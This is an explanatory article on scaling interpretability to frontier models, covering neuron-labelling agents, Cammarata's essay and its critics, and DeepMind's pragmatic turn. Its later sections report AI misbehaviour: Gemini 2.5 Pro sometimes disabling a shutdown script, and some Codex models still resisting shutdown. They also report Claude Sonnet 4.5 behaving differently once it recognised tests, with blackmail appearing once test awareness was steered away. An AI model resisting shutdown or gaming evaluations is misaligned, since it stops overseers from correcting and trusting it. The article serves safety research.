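# Whether interpretability methods scale to frontier models with the help of language models, and the errors that help introduces

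## What interpretability tools do, and which parts of the work language models now do

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Anyone who has a network's weights can inspect every intermediate number in its computation, but it is hard to tell what those numbers mean.

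*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, describes the usual approach as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. The network under study, called the *subject model*, has usually been much smaller than *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given date.

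### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, many of which contain neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that token. A layer's activations are all the numbers that the model computes there while it processes a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the convenient case, in which a neuron has a large activation on the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, and turning the neuron up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. A researcher could label that neuron "blue".

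Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

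The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", neurons 1 and 3 for "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 for "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, so the code gains nothing at that size, but 512 neurons make 130,816 pairs. The code can be ambiguous, because a cat sitting on a chair makes all three neurons fire, and "bread" then seems to be present as well. It therefore works only when few concepts occur together, which is roughly true of text, since most sentences aren't about cats, chairs or bread.

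Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model perfectly predicts the token after A but guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

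Single neurons make poor units of analysis, so researchers look instead for *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that they take to represent one concept each. A direction is a list of proportions, one for each neuron. In a model with three neurons, the direction for "cat" might be 0.8 of the first, none of the second and 0.35 of the third.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds such directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary:

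x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the gap between x and its reconstruction, as well as the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they concentrated on one with 4,096. Astral Codex Ten highlights a feature from this model that represents "God".

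The autoencoder produces only directions and strengths. To give a feature a name such as "God", somebody has to read the texts on which the feature is active and work out what they have in common.

### Probes, patching and circuits

To build a *linear probe*, a researcher starts with a concept, such as cats. She collects texts with and without cats in them, records the subject model's activations on each, and fits a simple classifier that predicts whether a text contains cats from a weighted sum of those activations. The weights give her a cat direction. Developers already use probes on frontier models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built one for evaluation awareness, an internal sign that the model represents a situation as a test, and found it in Claude Mythos Preview between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. Probes take little compute, but they find only concepts that somebody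 thought to label. Because they detect correlation, they can also find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, as Sharkey and colleagues explain.

*Activation patching* tests whether a component of a model affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "the capital of France is", replacing one component's output with the one saved from the Italian prompt. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. Sharkey and colleagues note that the test misses components whose output is the same in both runs. Both prompts ask for a city, for example, so swapping the output of a component that carries the fact "the answer is a city" changes nothing.

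A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a particular task. The standard example involves two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Suppose a passage mentions "Maria Okafor" and later reaches "Maria" again. One head has recorded at each token which token came before it, and the other uses these records to find what followed "Maria" last time, which makes "Okafor" a likely next word. To find circuits, researchers choose a task, patch components to see which ones matter, guess what each of these does, and design experiments to test the guesses. This last stage has no fixed procedure, depends on the researcher's intuition, and usually takes several rounds. A good circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task and includes all the components that matter for it and no others.

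### Three meanings of "scale"

The question of whether these tools scale can mean three things, and readers can easily mistake a "yes" to one for a "yes" to another.

Scaling can be a question of whether a tool can run on a large model at all, given the computation it needs. Sparse autoencoders can. Researchers have fitted a dictionary of 16 million features to OpenAI's GPT-4, a case Sharkey and colleagues discuss. But each layer needs its own autoencoder, which typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Patching also takes a lot of computation, because every component tested requires a fresh run of the model. With millions of features to test, researchers use approximations that estimate the effects of many patches at once, and these are sometimes inaccurate.

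It can also be a question about labour: is there enough of it to analyse all the parts that the computation turns up?

Scaling can also be a question of whether the resulting explanations are still correct. An explanation can take little work to produce and be convincing, and also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators interpreted the same direction in dramatically different ways depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. More computing power or more annotators would not have helped, because a thousand people reading examples from one collection could all have settled on the same mistaken answer.

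Labour is the first limit on analysis by hand. If an autoencoder on one layer of a large model yields 34 million features, and a person needs five minutes to look over the examples for each feature and write a label, labelling them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 people working full time for a year. Most of that work would have to be done again for the next model. A language model given 2,000 tokens of example text per feature would process 68 billion tokens, which would cost about $270,000 at an assumed price of $4 per million input tokens.

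These figures are illustrative. They leave out the tokens that the language model writes, every other layer, and any checking of the labels. Even if those items multiplied the bill by ten, a frontier developer could pay it. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection of features and circuits impractical at current model sizes, and the arithmetic supports this. The money pays for the labour of labelling, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right.

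### The jobs language models now do

Language models have taken over four kinds of work, which differ in how much they leave for a person to decide.

Language models have the least autonomy when they write labels. An *explainer* is a language model that receives the texts on which a neuron or feature is most active and writes a short description of what those texts share, such as "Python code related to file I/O operations". OpenAI established this approach in 2023, when its researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. A person still decides which examples the explainer receives and the format of its answer.

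The next step is to score the labels. In the most common method, the *scorer*, also a language model, receives a label and some new text and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes, describes an alternative in which a language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the score is how much more strongly the unit responds to them than to unrelated text. Both scores depend on the subject model's own activations, so they are more than one language model's opinion of another's writing. However, they only measure how well a label describes what activates a feature, so a label can score well without explaining how the feature affects the model's output.

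An *interpretability agent* designs and runs its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one, MAIA, which studies image models. MAIA gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a set of tools and a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" The agent can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit existing ones, and use the results to choose its next experiment. For example, if the neuron is active on photographs of dogs on grass, the agent can replace the grass with snow and see whether the activation falls. An explainer limited to a fixed set of photographs can't test whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass.

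Newer agents work on language models too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes competing explanations of a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models and tests them with prompts written for the purpose. A second loop searches the activations for features worth explaining. They report that the system gives better explanations than a single pass of labelling does. In such a system the language model both chooses and interprets the evidence, and a person sees the record afterwards.

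An *activation verbaliser* is a model that researchers train to turn another model's activations directly into ordinary sentences. This skips most of these steps, including building a dictionary of features and labelling them. For example, a researcher might give the verbaliser the activations from the end of "the capital of Italy is" and ask what the subject model is about to write. Developers typically start from a copy of the subject model and train it further, which Barez and colleagues report usually works better than starting from a different model. A label comes with example texts that anyone can reread, and an agent can leave a log of its experiments, but a verbaliser produces only the sentence, so checking it requires other evidence.

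Two questions remain. Do the tools carry over from small models to frontier models, and how much error do language models add when they help? The second question matters more than it would with human assistants, because people make mistakes somewhat independently, whereas a single explainer can repeat the same systematic mistake across every feature it labels, as Barez and colleagues warn. In a dictionary of 34 million features, a one per cent error rate would mean 340,000 wrong labels, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

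The questions are hard to answer separately. Sharkey and colleagues observe that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. A fluent label is therefore weak evidence that the feature stands for anything. A poor label is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed the concept or the autoencoder may have produced a feature with no single concept behind it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need *ground truth*, a correct answer known independently of the method under test, or a *null model*, such as a network with random weights, in which there is nothing to find and any confident explanation must be a mistake.

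## The case that large models can be read once AI does the reading

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that researchers can read most of a language model one neuron at a time, with AI agents doing much of the work. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view. At OpenAI he co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started the project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

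If he is right, researchers can skip much of the work that sparse autoencoders require. Reading neurons directly requires no dictionary training and keeps what an autoencoder would fail to reconstruct. The number of neurons is also fixed, at 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, so researchers don't have to decide whether to look for 4,096 features or 16 million.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay, quotes Cammarata's outline of the argument. The first step is that networks learn by grouping related things together, with few if any exceptions, so nothing prevents researchers from studying them directly. The second is that this study goes much better with modern models and tools than most people expect. The third is that each explanation makes the next one easier to find. The last, which Cammarata marks as highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs. The evidence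 is much stronger for the first two steps than for the last two.

### Rereading the old evidence

The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, is in Inception v1, a network Google built in 2014. For years researchers cited it as a textbook case of a network packing unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks the common factor is a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for fox faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

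These extra cases are some evidence that the neuron detects a V shape, since a neuron that merely stored "cat" and "car" together wouldn't be expected to react to a pool table. But they don't settle what the neuron is for. HeadTopics describes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. A plain V on a white page and a cat's face turned so that it no longer tapers would help to separate a pure shape detector from a cat-and-car detector that responds more to pointed shapes. The shape detector should react to the plain V and not to the face. A neuron that also reacts to bonnets and pool tables is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether the network has recognised a cat.

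The old case also included a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which Cammarata and Chris Olah showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature in those neurons and later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

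Cammarata's training experiments are more persuasive. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition account is right, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things in each neuron because they have fewer neurons available. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories. A large version has neurons for many specific kinds of car, while a small one has a single neuron that covers them all. He judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret, but he has put the network online so readers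 can check.

Refuting superposition completely would still not show that neurons are readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. In the simplest, a network has no more concepts than neurons but stores each concept in a direction that runs across several neurons. In a network with two neurons, for example, both might be positive for "cat", while for "car" the first is positive and the second negative. The network has room for both concepts, but neither neuron means anything alone. Cammarata therefore needs direct evidence that the neurons of language models are readable, which an image network can't provide.

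### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalisation*. During training, a neuron also starts to detect things close to what it already detects, and then things close to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The finished neuron appears to respond to two unrelated patterns, but watching it develop over training shows a chain of short steps between them. Cammarata and his co-authors first raised the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop this way, and he says it has held up everywhere he has looked since. He later retrained Inception v1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had spread to patterns similar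 to the ones they already responded to.

If a network extends a neuron's meaning step by step, one meaning is a clue to the others, and an investigator who finds an odd example has a reason to keep looking for the link. Knowing one meaning doesn't help in guessing the others under superposition, where the network puts unrelated meanings in the same neuron wherever there is room.

Mowshowitz quotes a case in which closer inspection revealed a pattern in a seemingly arbitrary neuron. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of seemingly random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali also led back to "pr".

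A human labeller would probably have given up on that neuron. Few people can read both Bengali and Base64, but a language model can, and it can label every neuron in the network. Cammarata thinks size helps too, because bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. His example is a neuron that responds to a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

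Others at Goodfire share the expectation about size. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Goodfire researcher Thomas Fel told TIME's Harry Booth that larger models have cleaner representations of their concepts. Booth calls this a bet, and Goodfire had tried the technique they discussed only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

An explainer that can find "pr" in an encoded web address may also be able to find a common thread in almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues warn that even arbitrary directions tend to suggest a plausible explanation, and this warning matters more as explainers get better. Anyone can check the explanation of the "pr" neuron by decoding the strings, but an explanation like "righteousness about a bargain" is much harder to refute.

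### The share of neurons with one job

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's range. In models of this kind, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes the first through a gate, which lets little through unless the sum is positive, and multiplies the result by the second. The second sum can be negative, so the neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also treats the two extremes separately.

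Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look somewhat better. A neuron whose positive end detects French verbs and whose negative end detects tax law would count as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one function and the exceptions fall at random, only 81 per cent of neurons have one function at each end, and in some of those the two ends have different functions.

A software tool judged the context around activations, and Cammarata looked more closely at some smaller sets himself. He notes in a footnote that the tool made mistakes. It gave a neuron that responds to the Titanic several "unrelated jobs", many of which were places where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it had looked only at the text before each activation. In the sets he examined himself, he estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting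 only strong activations. That is a laxer standard than "one main job", and the samples were small.

The Titanic mistake made a neuron look worse than it was. Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice, because researchers have little reason to recheck a neuron that has already passed. The footnote gives no estimate of how common either kind of mistake is, so nobody can correct the reported share for judging errors.

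The shares also depend on which activations one includes and what one counts as related. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related. Someone who set a lower threshold for activations, or who treated the same idiom in two languages as two things, would get different percentages from the same network. Cammarata would rather have published no single score and took the number out of a draft, but he put it back because early reviewers felt lost without it.

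The figures are more dramatic for GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata's project had interpreted 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now reckons that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.7 per cent, which Cammarata describes as the project's most generous measure, was the share of neurons whose labels scored above 0.7 on an automatic test of how well they predicted activations, where a perfect label scores 1. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fall below that threshold, because GPT-4 worded its label badly or because the scorer made poor predictions from a good label.

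Mowshowitz similarly objects to comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B. To find out how much of the gain is real, someone would have to run the 2023 test on new labels for GPT-2 XL.

The gap between 70 and 90 per cent also doesn't show that bigger models are cleaner. Qwen3-32B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but it is several years newer and has a different architecture and training data. The figures also measure different things, since one counts neurons and the other counts poles. The resized versions of Inception v1 are a fairer test of size, though only for image models.

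Cammarata also claims similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He names only one, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and leaves the details to the companion paper.

### The companion paper and an outside test

That paper appeared on 10 November 2026, with Cammarata as its last author. Its main results come from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they don't replicate the audit of Qwen3-32B or confirm the claim about Kimi K3. This model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token. The results are still better evidence than the essay's percentages, because the researchers tested what the descriptions could predict and intervened on the neurons.

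Tigges and colleagues first tested how much of a neuron's activity matters by switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the model. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suits the practice of writing labels from the strongest examples, which would mislead if mid-range activations had most of the influence. But the 2.9 per cent rise is an average over ordinary text. Loss could rise much more on a few rare kinds of text, and safety researchers are often interested in rare behaviour.

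The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted the results into *modes*, groups of similar functions. Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode whose effects far outweigh the rest. One neuron for "Colorado", for example, has a rare second mode for "Tornado".

Research agents wrote the descriptions after running their own experiments. The researchers then gave each description to a language model acting as judge, which predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because the label "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" does. A judge with that accuracy could also raise many false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and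 the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the judge would flag about 50 of 1,000 passages wrongly and one correctly.

A harder test required simulating a neuron's activation on every token from its description. The researchers switched off the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage they could repair by substituting the simulated activations. Where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the reparable damage. The description "American states" would do badly on this test, because it would predict activity on Texas and Ohio as well. The test leaves out weak activations, so the figure is little evidence of how well descriptions predict them.

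The judge also wrote new text from the descriptions, and some of it made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents are therefore unlikely to have just summarised passages they had seen. The test shows that a description identifies something that excites the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other triggers.

The paper's conclusion is milder than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions and that a short description can capture them.

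Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published a test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that passes from layer to layer. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

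One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but its output is the same in both cases. An earlier automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John. This supports Cammarata's view that some apparent mixtures come from how researchers look at neurons. Their work is not a second estimate of his 90 per cent figure, because they counted what a neuron contributes at a given moment, while he judged what each pole does over many texts.

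### Whether understanding compounds

Cammarata thinks the size of frontier models will make them easier to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the task to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which every piece a solver fits constrains the rest. Neurons constrain one another through the weights that connect them. Suppose an agent has labelled one neuron "V shapes" and another "whiskers", and a third neuron, in the next layer, has large positive weights from both. "Cat face" is then a much better guess for the third than "snail". Such clues rule out more as more neurons are labelled, because each new label has to agree with more neighbours.

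For the same reason, Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. An investigator who searches unlabelled neurons for "deception" has chosen the concept in advance. But the network may build deceptive behaviour from smaller pieces that nobody would think to look for, and investigators would find these only as the surrounding neurons were labelled.

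The crossword comparison is weaker when the same language model writes every label. A wrong answer in a crossword usually makes some crossing word impossible, so the solver discovers the mistake. Labels constrain each other less than crossing letters do, and a model that reads the neighbouring labels before it writes a new one can phrase almost anything to fit. An early mistake could then spread through the map while every label seemed to confirm the others.

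Researchers could test whether understanding compounds by having agents label one group of neurons with the neighbours' labels in view and a similar group without them, then comparing how well the two sets of labels predict activations on new text. If understanding compounds, the first set should predict better, and its lead should grow as the agents label more of the network. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the claim is a reasonable conjecture, and much of the hope for interpreting frontier models depends on it.

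### What the critics dispute

Some of the strongest praise came from people at OpenAI. An employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might go down as a major moment in scientific history, and Dean Ball called the day it was published perhaps one of the most important in deep learning. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Ball was more cautious in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he allowed that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean for the field.

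Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes another commentator who said Leo Gao thought the essay was "fine". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

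The disagreement is partly about words. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity in language models as widespread and presents a system of several agents to explain neurons with more than one meaning. Either side could cite a neuron that covers "iy" and "do it yourself" as an example.

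Cammarata's essay argues that the reason things share a neuron is what matters. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few meanings grouped together because the network treats them as similar. He adds that calling a neuron "polysemantic" often means that the observer has not yet found a good explanation for it.

The "pr" neuron lends this argument some support, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If we blame the observer for every unexplained neuron, no neuron can count against the claim that networks are clean. We can avoid this problem by having a judge use each description to predict where the neuron fires and how strongly. A vague description may satisfy a sympathetic reader, but it will fail this test. The 73 per cent in the companion paper is therefore a better reply to Nanda than the 90 per cent in the essay.

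Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, an objection that would hold even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times gives the far-fetched example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron does alone leaves out what neurons do together, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata wants to study circuits as well as neurons, which would recover some of the combinations but would not show that he had found all those that matter.

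The neurons he can't yet explain add to the problem. In a model with 10 million poles, 2 to 4 per cent would be 200,000 to 400,000, and nobody has shown that dangerous behaviour would not involve them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky has become slightly less pessimistic. Cammarata wrote a follow-up after the online discussion, and his revision of 30 October conceded some points about the cat-and-car neuron.

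*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, includes two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right if they refer to different kinds of understanding. Someone may know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the network computes that response from thousands of inputs, or what it does with the result.

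Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need a set of tools. He considers the layers that contain neurons fairly tractable already, but expects the residual stream and attention to require other methods. Goodfire is pursuing some of these. Its *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that networks arrange some concepts along curves, with the days of the week in a loop. Such a loop can span many neurons, so even a complete and correct list of single-neuron labels could leave out the order of the days.

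## The case for partial answers tested on practical tasks

Neel Nanda doubted that Cammarata's essay changed the big picture. Ten months before it appeared, on 1 December 2025, he and seven colleagues published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that the company's interpretability team, which he led, no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Both teams can study their employers' frontier models directly, so they have seen how the older tools perform on them.

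### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda and his colleagues were disappointed that ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had made so little progress. Several obstacles they list would remain even with unlimited labour for labelling. One is the gap between real activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, which shows no sign of closing. The gap contains useful information, since larger autoencoders recover some of it as new concepts.

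Networks also compensate for damage. Suppose one component normally adds ten points to the score of the right answer. A researcher switches it off, and a second component then adds eight points more than usual. The score falls by only two points, so the first component looks unimportant.

Modern models are also harder to study because of how people use them. An agent may run fifty commands before it does something odd. By then the network has processed thousands of tokens, and each step has depended on earlier random choices and on what the agent's tools returned. Most interpretability techniques were designed for much simpler cases.

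The other reason for the change was that models had become more interesting to study. They now show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising that they are being tested and acting differently. Researchers can also train a model to have a particular flaw, which gives them ground truth for checking their methods.

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A group led by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey countered this with a *steering vector*. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that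 direction from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

A single pair of prompts was enough to build the vector, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda and his colleagues conclude that researchers can repair a broken safety test without understanding most of what the model is doing.

The 8 per cent is less certain than it looks, as Google DeepMind's team partly acknowledges. The vector could contain something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would produce the behaviour the researchers then measured. The team doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check for it. Lindsey's group also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone in a test scenario, while another vector did increase blackmail. The measured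 rate can therefore depend on which vector researchers choose, and they can't identify the right one just by checking that the model has stopped mentioning tests.

### Tasks with a checkable outcome

The DeepMind team's method starts with a *North Star*, a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team picks a *proxy task*, a problem on a current model with an objective result. A proxy task is worth using only if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

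The team adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, and a perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but the team could not say what a somewhat smaller error allowed anyone to do. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

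The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were useful for. It had predicted, for instance, that a probe built from a few interpretable features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it generally did not. Autoencoders did better when researchers had no particular concept in mind. In one project, they revealed features that seemed to be active only when the model had learned facts about the person or thing under discussion. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar subjects, or respond "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful for discovery but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

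A reconstruction score is meaningful only to people who already think reconstruction matters, whereas a sceptic can check whether a model stopped inventing answers. The team therefore wants researchers to confirm their findings in terms that don't come from interpretability itself. In the team's example, saying that a feature affects the model and looks like evaluation awareness is weak evidence. Showing that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail is better evidence. This kind of confirmation also guards against the fluent but wrong explanations that language models can write.

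A task can also test understanding directly. In work the DeepMind team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. But the colleagues had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts that these approaches would work on a model whose hidden goal had arisen by accident.

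Any proxy can mislead in this way if researchers optimise for it too hard. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly admits to lying. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Examining the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence over the maths, it complied every time.

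They solved the puzzle without interpretability tools in the usual sense. But their explanation has limits. They report that when the research group Palisade later gave OpenAI's Codex models the clearer instruction, some still occasionally resisted.

The team treats language-model labour as useful but doesn't base its strategy on it. It counts investigations agents can now carry out among the field's real successes and lists teaching agents to do interpretability as a promising area. It also suggests that researchers could prepare for models whose outputs people can't reliably judge by showing a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not looking at them themselves.

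Agents are better suited to proxy tasks, where they can try many approaches and measure which ones work, than to complete reverse-engineering. The post does not claim that agents will make complete reverse-engineering feasible, and more labour would do little about the obstacles it lists. For example, an agent could label every feature in a dictionary without explaining anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

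### Anthropic's turn towards present-day safety work

Anthropic earlier had some of the most ambitious goals in the field. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team tried to do this by fully reverse-engineering them.

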